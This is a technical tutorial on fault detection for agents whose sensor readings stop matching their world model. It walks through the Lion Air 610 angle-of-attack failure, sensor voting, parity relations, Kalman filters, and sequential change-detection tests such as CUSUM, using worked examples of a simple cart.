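# Detecting when an AI agent's perception no longer matches its world model

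## How an agent's senses and its model of the world come apart

An agent is a system that takes readings from sensors and acts on them, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot, or a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts the next reading from past readings and actions. Engineers may have written the model as equations, or a neural network may have learned it from data. Predictions and readings normally agree, apart from some noise. They stop agreeing when a sensor breaks, when someone feeds it false signals, or when the agent enters surroundings that its model does not describe, and the agent may not notice. Control engineers call this problem fault detection and isolation. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data.

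### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 carrying 189 people took off from Jakarta. It crashed into the sea about eleven minutes later, killing everyone aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists nine contributing factors. They include pilot training, maintenance records and certification, and several concern the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

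The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each has a vane that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. From the takeoff roll until the recording ended, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right. Two minutes after liftoff, the left sensor read 18° and the right −3°. Engineers had installed the left sensor the day before, and a repair shop had miscalibrated it earlier. The sensor it replaced was also faulty, but that fault was easy to notice because warning flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude when the data became invalid. The replacement gave a steady, wrong reading that looked valid. The aircraft's computers monitored the electrical circuits inside each sensor but did not detect the error.

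Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on that number. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack grew too high in manual flight with the flaps up. MCAS ran on one of two flight computers, each of which used only the sensor on its own side. The computers alternate between flights, but the left one is always used first after power-up, and this was the first flight of the morning, so MCAS was using the left sensor. When the crew retracted the flaps, it pushed the nose down for ten seconds. Its designers expected the angle to fall after that, and MCAS would then reverse the adjustment. But the reading stayed high, so MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after each time the pilots trimmed it back up, and it did so more than twenty times. The captain trimmed enough to counter it. The first officer, after taking over the controls, did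 not trim for long enough, and the pull needed on the control column passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

The second sensor disagreed with the first the whole time. Boeing's requirements included an alert for when the two angles differed by 10° or more for 10 continuous seconds, but in the delivered software the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional cockpit display. Only about a fifth of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not one of them. To explain why MCAS used one sensor, KNKT points to Boeing's hazard analysis, which rated an unintended activation as "major", one grade below "hazardous", because Boeing assumed pilots would promptly counter it. A "major" rating did not require a second input. In March 2019, another 737 MAX with an erroneous angle-of-attack reading crashed in Ethiopia.

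### The loop

Every agent repeats the same loop. The world is in some state, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation through a sensor channel, which is everything between the world and the number the agent reads, including the instrument, its mounting, the data link and the software. The agent uses its observations to form a belief about the state, then chooses an action based on that belief, following a rule called its policy. The world then changes according to its dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The loop then repeats with a new observation.

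On each round, an agent with a world model also predicts the new observation before it arrives. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value. A single large residual may be noise, so only a lasting disagreement between the two values counts as a mismatch.

MCAS had a policy but, for this purpose, no world model. Even a crude one would have helped. At one point the flight recorder showed the airplane climbing with its nose pitched up 3°. In still air, an airplane climbing at that pitch has an angle of attack of a few degrees at most, which is inconsistent with a sensor reading 21° too high. This contradiction was detectable without the right-hand sensor, but the control law did not check for it.

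By default, a learned policy handles nonsensical input no better than a hand-written rule does, and it doesn't visibly fail either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a framework for testing detectors, used a neural network that had learned by trial and reward to land a simulated spacecraft. The network takes in eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and computes a value for each of four actions: do nothing, or fire one of three engines. The agent takes the action with the highest value. If the tilt reading is replaced with zero, or all eight readings with random numbers, the network still computes four values and the agent still acts on the highest. The network has no output to indicate that its inputs make no sense. For this reason, Mittag and colleagues warn of silent degradation, and a separate detector has to monitor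 the policy.

The loop also makes matters worse because an agent's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's answer does not affect the next photograph it receives. One wrong reading can lead to a wrong action, which can put the agent in a state it would never otherwise have visited. Its policy may perform poorly there even with perfect sensors.

### A cart, and three ways to fool it

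A much simpler example is a cart rolling along a straight line at 10 m/s. Once a second it receives its position from a satellite receiver, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 m, and its speed from a wheel sensor, with a typical error of 0.1 m/s. The change in position over one second should match the wheel speed, so each reading can be used to check the other. If the position goes from 100.3 m to 110.1 m while the wheel sensor reads 10.1 m/s, the cart has moved 9.8 m according to the receiver and 10.1 m according to the wheel sensor. The 0.3 m gap is well within the noise. Engineers call this kind of check a parity relation, meaning a combination of readings and commands that should equal zero apart from noise.

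Now suppose the position starts to advance by only 7 m each second while the wheel sensor goes on reading 10 m/s. Something is wrong, and there are three kinds of thing it could be:

- **Damage.** The wheel sensor has stuck at 10, and the cart has really slowed to 7 m/s.
- **Spoofing.** Someone is broadcasting false satellite signals that drag the reported position back by 3 m every second. The cart is still doing 10.
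- **A new environment.** The cart has rolled onto ice. Its wheels turn at 10 m/s and it slides forward at 7.

The gap is 3 m in each case, so the gap by itself cannot name the cause.

A stuck or spoofed sensor gives the cart wrong readings of a world that behaves as it always did. On ice, both instruments are accurate, but the cart travels a different distance for each turn of the wheel. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the observations a sensory anomaly and a change in the dynamics a semantic anomaly. The two can be closely related, as in a pair of the paper's test environments that use the same random noise generator but add the noise in different places. The sensory version adds noise after the world has moved, and only to the agent's copy of the state, leaving the true state unchanged. The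 semantic version adds it to the state itself before the world takes its next step, so every disturbance affects what happens later.

An agent needs to tell whether its sensing or the world's dynamics have changed, because the two call for opposite remedies. It should rely on its world model if the sensing has changed, and on its sensors if the dynamics have changed. On ice, for example, the dynamics have changed, so an agent that distrusts its sensors discards the only accurate information it has.

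The three causes do not correspond one-to-one with the two kinds of change. Damage to a motor alters the dynamics but leaves the sensors intact. In one of the faults that Mittag and colleagues simulate, the spacecraft repeats a single engine action whatever its policy commands. Surroundings can also impair the sensing. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which does not change how the robot moves.

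### Detect, isolate, respond

Whatever the cause of a mismatch, a person or system must detect it, isolate the sensor or component behind it, and respond safely. Flight 610 shows that detection may be of little use without isolation. The faulty angle-of-attack reading also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. Within seconds of liftoff, the cockpit showed a message that the left and right airspeeds disagreed, followed by one for altitude, but neither identified the angle-of-attack sensor. The first officer spent minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The first officer also asked a controller to confirm the altitude on radar. As KNKT notes, the radar receives its altitude from the aircraft, so the controller's answer could not independently check the altitude on the display.

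A different crew had flown the same airplane with the same bad sensor the day before. Their manual didn't mention MCAS either, and it took them about 3 minutes 40 seconds and a dozen MCAS activations to cut power to the trim motor. That stopped the activations, and they landed safely in Jakarta. So a crew can sometimes respond well with only a partial diagnosis. But their log entry left out the trim cutout, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

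Boeing's redesign first addressed how the aircraft detects and responds to sensor disagreement. The FAA's document collection, *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, lists new flight control software and a working disagree alert among the changes the regulator required. AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019) describes software in which MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted. On flight 610, they differed by almost four times that much. Keeping MCAS off is sensible because comparing only two sensors cannot show which one is wrong.

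Isolating the faulty sensor took longer. European regulators asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data as part of their agreement to let the airplane fly again. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, the resulting system uses five software monitors to track the two physical sensors and automatically remove one that malfunctions. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model to include the enhanced system, in October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, gives October 2029 as the deadline for updating the existing MAX fleet, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

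### Measuring a detector

A detector usually computes a score at every step, high when something looks wrong, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold trades false alarms for missed ones, or the reverse. Suppose four normal steps score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two abnormal steps score 3.5 and 5. A threshold of 3.2 catches both abnormal steps but also flags the normal step that scored 4, so the false alarm rate, the share of normal steps that raise an alarm, is one in four. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removes the false alarm but misses the abnormal step that scored 3.5.

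Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. The six scores above form eight pairs of one abnormal and one normal step. The abnormal step scores higher in seven of them, all except the pair where it scores 3.5 and the normal step scores 4, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

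AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises the alarm. If the cart reaches the ice at second 60 and the alarm comes at second 64, the detection delay is 4 seconds, during which the cart slides 28 m. The average delay depends on how testers count faults that never raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues count them as if the alarm had come at the last step. Their runs last up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, so a missed fault can be averaged in as a delay of about 330 steps. This makes a detector that misses many faults look like one that detects them slowly.

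The false alarm rate is the easiest metric to misread, because a low rate per step can still mean many false alarms per hour. Testers commonly set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores from fault-free data. At the 99.9th percentile, one normal step in a thousand triggers an alarm. An agent that checks its sensors ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so it would raise 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds, and the cart would hardly move if it stopped for each one.

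Real faults can be extremely rare. Boeing told KNKT of 25 false stall warnings, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737, or roughly one per ten million hours. A detector with 36 false alarms an hour would produce about 350 million for each real event, and any crew would start ignoring it long before one occurred.

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for the disagreement to last. Nasvytis and colleagues object that a decision based on each step's score alone discards the history. That history is useful because a smudged lens produces a run of similar errors, while errors from random noise scatter. The 737's disagree alert works on the same principle. It triggers only after the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors have differed by more than 10° for 10 seconds, which reduces false alarms but delays detection by those ten seconds.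 The delay would not have mattered on flight 610, since MCAS first activated almost two minutes after liftoff.

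## Predicting what a sensor should read from known physics

### Duplicate sensors and voting

The simplest way to predict a sensor's reading is to install a second sensor of the same kind. With only two, as on the 737 MAX, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but adding a third usually does. If three angle-of-attack vanes read 4.1°, 4.3° and 25°, the 25° is almost certainly wrong. Engineers call this comparison voting. A computer that always uses the middle value, here 4.3°, still gets a sensible reading if any one vane fails.

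The designers of the Space Shuttle started from this rule. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, they planned to compare the copies of a sensor, discard any value too far from the rest, and use the middle of three good values or the average of two. This was much harder than it sounds. The Shuttle hardly rotates in orbit, so its rate gyros, which measure rotation, normally read close to zero. A gyro that failed and gave a constant zero therefore matched the working ones, and comparing even four copies could not reveal the failure. The software could later discard a working gyro for disagreeing with the failed one, or two working gyros if two had failed unnoticed. The first remedy made the software switch between gyros so often that the thrusters burned much more fuel. The final remedy was far more complex than the original rule.

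Voting also fails when several copies fail in the same way. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at 4.2° and 4.6°, according to Germany's air accident investigator (BFU, 2015). As the airplane gained speed, the angle at which its stall protection acts fell below the frozen readings, and the flight computers pushed the nose down. The airplane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. During the descent, the computers rejected the third vane, the only one still working, because it disagreed with the other two. The crew had to hold the sidestick back for most of an hour, until technicians on the ground suggested which air data unit to switch off.

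Extra copies of a sensor also add cost, weight and power consumption. Chow (1980) points out in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* that comparing sensors with each other cannot detect a failed motor or control surface.

### A calculated value in place of a duplicate

Analytic redundancy means checking a sensor against a value computed from other sensors and known physics. For example, a speed sensor and an accelerometer can be checked against each other because the speed now must equal the speed a moment ago plus the acceleration multiplied by the time between. Chow calls this temporal redundancy because it links readings from different times. Direct redundancy links readings from the same instant. Space has three dimensions, so if four accelerometers point in suitably different directions, any one reading can be computed from the other three. Temporal relations can also include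 the commands sent to a motor, which makes them useful for detecting motor failures.

Much of the early work was on aircraft. Chow, Willsky and colleagues (1976), in *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft*, described a scheme for a NASA research jet with two sensors of each type. A difference between the two readings shows that one sensor has failed, and physical relations with other kinds of sensor identify which one, so the scheme doesn't need a third copy. Potter and Suman introduced mathematical terms such as parity equation and parity space in 1977. Their method covered only direct redundancy, according to Nyberg (1997), *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, extended it to readings taken at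 different times.

The upgraded 737 MAX, for example, has five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack vane behaves as it should at that stage of the flight. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the situations they cover. As the nose lifts at takeoff, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle. Once the airplane has built up speed, the vane should read near zero; on flight 610, the left vane read 18°. A bird strike may make a vane jump to a very high angle and lose its heating current. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which side is faulty.

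AirInsight quotes a Boeing engineer who calls the system "a virtual third source of angle-of-attack information". Boeing's engineers also searched several million 737 flight records for angle-of-attack failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. That is good evidence about missed faults, but Boeing does not say how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. US law will bar the FAA from certifying a newly built MAX as airworthy without this system or an equivalent from October 2027, a year after the agency approved the MAX 10 (Federal Register, 2025).

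### Parity space

Boeing's team found its checks by thinking about how vanes behave. Parity space is a systematic way to find every such relation, provided that engineers can write a linear model of the system:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The list u(k) holds the commands the agent sends to its motors, and y(k) holds the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself from one step to the next, and B describes what the commands add. C describes how the sensors measure the state, and D describes any direct effect of the commands on the readings. The equations do not yet include noise.

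The agent knows u and y but not x, so it needs combinations of readings in which x cancels out. Suppose it keeps the readings from s+1 consecutive steps, k−s to k. Applying the model repeatedly gives each of them in terms of the state at the start:

y(k−s) = C x(k−s) + effect of commands

y(k−s+1) = CA x(k−s) + effect of commands

and so on, down to

y(k) = CAˢ x(k−s) + effect of commands

The agent can calculate the effect of its own commands and subtract it from the sensor readings, leaving M x(k−s), where M is the matrix made by stacking C, CA, and so on up to CAˢ. If a vector of weights w satisfies wᵀM = 0, multiplying the adjusted readings by wᵀ gives zero whatever the state was. This relation is called a parity relation, and the set of all such w, which is the left null space of M, is called the parity space.

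When a sensor fails, its reading contains an error that the model does not include, and the weighted sum is generally no longer zero. The number of independent relations is the number of rows in M minus the rank of M (the number of linearly independent rows).

### The cart's two relations

The cart from the earlier example has a state of two numbers, position p and speed v, and it measures both once a second. Its command u is the change in speed that it asks of its motor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the speed changes only at the end of each second. With s = 1, the agent keeps two readings from each sensor, and the model gives all four in terms of the position, speed and command one second ago:

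| Reading | Position at k−1 | Speed at k−1 | Command at k−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(k−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v(k−1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p(k) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v(k) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The position and speed columns form M. It has four rows, but two numbers determine everything in them, so its rank is two and two relations are left over:

- **Position relation:** p(k) − p(k−1) − v(k−1) = 0
- **Speed relation:** v(k) − v(k−1) − u(k−1) = 0

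The weights for the position relation are −1, −1, 1 and 0, in the order of the table. This is the same check that compared the satellite receiver with the wheel sensor earlier, but here it follows from the matrix, so no one has to devise it by hand.

Noise in the readings makes the residuals noisy too, and the variances of independent errors add. The position relation uses two position readings and one speed reading, so its residual has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = √0.51, or about 0.71 m. For the speed relation, the standard deviation is about 0.14 m/s. When the cart slides on ice, its position residual of 3 m is more than four times the standard deviation. How large a residual should trigger an alarm is a separate statistical question.

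Some faults leave no trace in these relations. If the receiver starts to report positions 5 m too far forward, the position relation is off by 5 m for one second. After that, the error cancels because both position readings contain it. If the receiver had the error from the start, the cart could never detect it, because no other sensor measures the cart's position. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, found the same limit in a simulation of an F-16's vertical motion. A constant 1 m error in the altitude sensor set off the alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as with no fault. The aircraft needs another source of altitude to detect such a fault.

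### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter is another way to compute a residual. It keeps a running estimate of the state and updates it at every step:

1. **Predict.** It puts the last estimate and the last command into the model, which gives a predicted state and hence a predicted reading.
2. **Compare.** It subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. The difference is the innovation, and this is the residual.
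3. **Correct.** It adds the innovation, multiplied by a gain K, to the predicted state. The result is the new estimate.

The gain depends on how noisy the sensors are compared with the model's prediction. If a sensor is noisy, the gain should be small, so each reading moves the estimate only a little. Kalman's formula gives the gain that makes the estimate as accurate as possible on average. If the model and the noise levels are right and nothing has failed, the innovations average zero and each is unrelated to the ones before it.

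For the cart, a filter can track position alone and use the wheel reading to predict each second's movement. With the noise levels above, the gain settles at about 0.18. If the estimate is 100.0 m and the wheel sensor reads 10.1 m/s, the filter predicts 110.1 m one second later. If the receiver then reads 110.6 m, the innovation is 0.5 m, and the new estimate is 110.1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 110.19 m.

Writing out two consecutive steps shows how this relates to the parity relation:

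innovation now = p(k) − p(k−1) − v(k−1) + (1 − K) × previous innovation

So each innovation is the newest parity residual plus 82% of the previous innovation. In effect the filter adds up parity residuals and lets the old ones fade. With K = 1 nothing carries over, and the innovation is just the parity residual. With K = 0 nothing fades, and the cart predicts its position by adding up wheel readings from the start, without ever correcting the total. Chow describes these three ways of using a single relation. They respond quite differently to the same faults:

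| Method | Noise when nothing is wrong | Receiver jumps 5 m and stays there | Wheels turn at 10 m/s, cart slides at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check (K = 1) | 0.71 m | 5 m for one second, then 0 | 3 m every second |
| Kalman filter (K = 0.18) | 0.55 m | 5 m, fading to 0.7 m after ten seconds | Grows, levelling off near 17 m |
| Uncorrected prediction (K = 0) | 1.2 m after 100 seconds, 6 m after an hour | 5 m permanently | Grows by 3 m every second |

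The Kalman filter has the lowest noise and a much larger response to ice than the plain parity check, but it gradually absorbs a jump in the receiver. An agent that misses the jump in the first few seconds will probably never detect it, and by then its estimate of its own position is wrong. The uncorrected prediction keeps the evidence of the jump, but its noise grows without limit, so Chow suggests restarting it periodically.

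The connection also holds for systems other than the cart. Gustafsson shows that residuals from a Kalman filter over a fixed window of readings belong to the parity space, and calls the two designs "more or less equivalent". Nyberg proves that every linear residual generator is a parity relation passed through some filter, which the designer can choose freely. The choice of filter affects noise and timing, but no filter can reveal a fault that cancels out of every parity relation.

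### When the model is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed an exact model, which never exists in practice. Suppose drag takes away 10% of the cart's speed every second, and the engineers left it out of the model. At 10 m/s with the motor idle, the speed relation is off by 1 m/s every second, which is seven times its normal noise, even though nothing has failed. Raising the alarm threshold enough to ignore the drag would also hide real faults of the same size. Better sensors would not help, because the limit on detection here comes from the model.

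Chow's remedy is to build residuals mainly from the physics that engineers know best. An aircraft's acceleration is, by definition, the rate of change of its velocity. The aerodynamic forces that produce the acceleration also depend on velocity, but engineers know that dependence only from measurement, and their estimates can be quite inaccurate. A check based on the definition therefore still works when errors in those estimates would ruin a check based on the aerodynamics. Similarly, drag doesn't affect the cart's position relation, although that relation assumes the wheels don't slip.

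When every available relation is somewhat uncertain, Chow's method guards against the worst case by choosing the weights that minimise the largest average squared residual any plausible model could produce without a failure. The optimisation is difficult, and engineers have to repeat it for each relation and each operating condition. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) introduces a much easier method that ranks all the relations at once.

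They explain it with two sensors that measure the same quantity on different scales, so that y₂ = a y₁. Each pair of readings is a point on a graph, with y₁ on the horizontal axis and y₂ on the vertical axis. When both sensors work, every point lies on a line of slope a through the origin, and the residual y₂ − a y₁ shows how far a point is from that line. If the engineers know only that a lies between two values, healthy readings can fall anywhere in a wedge between two lines, and no single check gives zero for all of them. The best compromise is to measure the distance from a line through the middle of the wedge.

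For a larger system, the engineers list several plausible versions of the model. They build the stacked matrix M for each, scaled so that typical states have similar sizes, and place these matrices side by side. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far healthy readings extend in that direction. Directions with smaller values make more robust checks, because healthy readings have only small components along them under any version of the model.

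If the engineers use two versions of the cart's model, one without drag and one in which the cart loses 10% of its speed each second, and weight position and speed equally, the four singular values are 0, 0.06, 1.6 and 2.7. The 0 corresponds to the position relation, which holds exactly in both versions. The 0.06 corresponds to a compromise between the two speed relations, combined with part of the position relation to keep the directions perpendicular. The other two directions mostly reflect the cart's ordinary movement and are useless as checks. Because the values jump from 0.06 to 1.6, the engineers should keep only the first two directions. Lou and colleagues suggest using the singular values to compare sets of sensors before building anything, and their method can include noise by adding columns to the matrix.

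This ranking minimises a total over all the versions, so one unlikely version can still produce a large residual. Chow's worst-case method would guard against that. A check can also be robust simply because it barely responds to anything, including the fault that matters, so Lou and colleagues give a variant that looks for checks with small residuals in normal operation and large ones after a particular failure. More fundamentally, the method protects only against errors that someone thought to list. If none of the versions includes ice, the position relation looks reliable until the wheels start to slip.

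### Nonlinear or unknown physics

Few machines are linear over their whole range. Engineers usually approximate the physics by a linear model near one operating point, such as a particular speed and altitude. Away from that point, the matrices A, B and C change, and a detector using the old ones may report a fault when the aircraft has only climbed. Chow proposes calculating weights in advance for a range of operating points and switching between them. Engineers can also write nonlinear parity equations directly, but they can't use the null-space calculation to find them.

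If the equations are unknown, parity relations can be estimated from data. Gustafsson records readings and commands while the system is working normally, then uses principal component analysis to find combinations that hardly vary, which serve as approximate parity relations. In a simulated electric motor with the same structure as the cart, this method detected faults almost as well as the true equations did, at nearly the same false alarm rate of about 5%. In the F-16 simulation, it correctly identified a faulty speed sensor 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the true equations, and did as well as they did on the other five faults.

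The results are encouraging, but both simulations were linear, and the normal data covered the test conditions. A combination may have hardly varied during training because of a physical law, or only because the machine never did anything that would change it, and the data look the same in both cases. Gustafsson warns that such a residual can grow and cause a false alarm when the system reaches an operating point absent from its training data. World models learned by neural networks carry the same risk.

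## Deciding when a disagreement is too large to be noise

Parity relations and Kalman filters give the agent a noisy residual at every step, but it still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm.

Suppose the cart reaches ice that is less slippery than in the earlier example. Its wheels turn at 10 m/s but it slides forward at 8 m/s, so each second it falls 2 m short of the predicted position. That is 2.8 times the position residual's standard deviation of 0.71 m. Below, z(t) is the shortfall at step t divided by that standard deviation, so it averages 0 on dry ground and 2.8 on this ice. The calculations first assume that the noise is normally distributed (bell-shaped) and independent from step to step. The cart's noise is not independent, and a later part of this section corrects for that.

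### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule raises an alarm when |z(t)| > c. With c = 3, the usual "three-sigma" limit, healthy noise triggers it on 0.27% of steps, or about once every six minutes for the cart. On the ice, z(t) passes 3 on about 42% of steps, so the alarm comes after 2.4 steps on average. If the cart slips by only one standard deviation (0.71 m each second), z(t) passes 3 on 2.3% of steps, and the alarm comes after 44 steps on average.

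The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls this rule a Shewhart chart. For a given false alarm rate, it has the best chance of catching a change on the step when it happens. On later steps it wastes information because it ignores every earlier reading.

The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the noise level. If satellite signals bounce off tall buildings and raise the residual's standard deviation from 0.71 m to 1 m, the same limit gives a false alarm every half minute.

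### The chi-squared test

An agent with several residuals can combine them into one number:

q(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)

Here r(t) lists the residuals, and the matrix Σ holds their variances and covariances. If the noise is normal, q(t) follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of residuals. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) points out that the threshold then depends only on p and the false alarm rate the engineers want.

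With one residual, q is z², and a threshold of 9 is equivalent to the three-sigma limit. With the cart's two residuals, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is 11.8. Suppose the position residual is 1.9 m and the speed residual is 0.38 m/s. Each is about 2.7 standard deviations, so neither exceeds the three-sigma limit alone, but q is 13.0 and the test raises an alarm.

A windowed version adds up q over the last ℓ steps and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with pℓ degrees of freedom. For one residual and ten steps, the threshold is about 27. Once a slip of one standard deviation has lasted all ten steps, the total exceeds 27 about 17% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a single-step test. But squaring discards the sign, so ten small errors in the same direction give the same total as ten of the same size that alternate in direction. Adding the ten values of z before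 squaring would detect the slip more than half the time. The squared version is more useful when a fault could push the residuals in any direction or make them noisier without shifting their average.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the amount of data depend on how clear the evidence is. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two complete descriptions of the data, p₀ for healthy readings and p₁ for faulty ones, and multiplies up their ratio:

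Λ(t) = [p₁(z(1)) / p₀(z(1))] × … × [p₁(z(t)) / p₀(z(t))]

The agent declares a fault when Λ rises to an upper limit, declares itself healthy when Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading. For a false alarm probability α and a miss probability β, Wald's approximate upper and lower limits are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying likelihood ratios. If a fault shifts z by μ, each reading adds μz − μ²/2 to log Λ. For the cart that is 2.8z − 3.92, which averages −3.92 on dry ground and +3.92 on the ice. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, log Λ must reach 6.9 to signal a fault, which takes about two steps on the ice.

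Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whether or not there is a fault. The proof assumes the exact limits, which are hard to calculate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the approximate limits would be right only if Λ landed exactly on them, but in practice it jumps past them. One of the two error rates can then exceed its target, although their sum cannot exceed α + β. Often both are below target, which means the test took more readings than it needed. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015), limits set for 10% errors on a simulated correlated signal gave error rates of 4.1% and 5.35%.

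The larger problem for a working agent is that the SPRT treats its data as either all healthy or all faulty. Suppose the cart runs the test for a slip of one standard deviation with no lower limit. Each healthy step lowers log Λ by 0.5 on average, so after an hour on dry ground log Λ is near −1,800. When the cart reaches ice that causes this slip, log Λ takes another hour to climb back to zero. Engineers can restart the test whenever it reaches the lower limit, or modify it, as they did for NASA's F-8 research jet.

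### CUSUM

In 1954, Page removed the accumulated credit by never letting the total fall below zero. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

with an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards in normal operation, and a fault larger than k makes it drift upwards. Take k = 0.5 and h = 8, and suppose that the cart, with S at zero, falls short by 1.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 m in its first four seconds on the ice. S goes to 1.9, 4.3, 6.5 and 8.8, and the alarm comes on the fourth step. None of the four readings passes three sigma.

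On average the ice adds 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 per step, so S needs about four steps to pass 8. A slip of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per step and needs about sixteen. The table compares these delays with those of single-step limits, counting only alarms for shortfalls:

| Rule | Steps between false alarms | Delay for a 2 m slip | Delay for a 0.71 m slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| z > 3 | 740 | 2.4 steps | 44 steps |
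| z > 3.9 | About 20,000 | 7 steps | About 500 steps |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 8 | About 19,000 | 4 steps | 16 steps |

The three-sigma limit detects the 2 m slip sooner than CUSUM, but only because it allows about 25 times as many false alarms. At a similar false alarm rate, CUSUM detects the 2 m slip somewhat faster and the small slip about thirty times faster.

The log-likelihood ratio for a shift of μ is μ(z − μ/2), so setting k = μ/2 tunes CUSUM to a shift of μ. With k = 0.5, CUSUM is a running version of Wald's test for a shift of one standard deviation. If a fault shifts z by less than k, the sum has no upward drift and any alarm is due to chance. For the cart, this applies to any slip under 0.36 m per second, even though a slip of 0.3 m per second adds up to more than a kilometre in an hour.

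A second CUSUM can detect errors in the other direction. The input can be a sensor residual or another signal, such as the training loss of a learned world model.

### Faults of unknown size

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test doesn't need a fault size in advance. At each step it tries every possible starting time s and, for each one, the fault size that fits the readings best. For a constant shift in normal noise, the best-fitting size is the average of z since s, and the test statistic is

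G(t) = max over s of [z(s) + … + z(t)]² / [2(t − s + 1)]

This gives 14.5 for the four readings on the ice, starting from the first. The test also estimates that the slip began four steps ago and averages 1.9 m, which helps identify the cause.

Trying many sizes and starting times gives noise more chances to look like a fault, so the GLR test needs a higher threshold than CUSUM for the same false alarm rate. It also needs more computation. CUSUM stores one number, but after an hour the cart's GLR test has to check 3,600 starting times. Xie and colleagues note that the statistic generally can't be updated step by step, so engineers limit it to a recent window. With a short window, the test detects small faults late or not at all. A slip of 0.3 m per second, for example, takes around ninety steps to bring G up to 8.

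### False alarms against delay

Raising any of these thresholds reduces false alarms but delays detection. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM would have detected the change sooner, but it raises a false alarm at step 112.

For CUSUM, the exchange rate between the two is favourable. If γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, then for large γ

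average delay ≈ log γ / D

where D is the average amount that each faulty reading adds to the log-likelihood ratio. (Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For a shift of μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs about 4.6 extra steps for a fault of one standard deviation. For the 2 m slip, it costs a CUSUM tuned to that slip about 0.6 of a step.

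Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. In 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at any false alarm rate, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) recounts. The worst-case delay is the average delay when the change starts at the least favourable time, after the least favourable readings.

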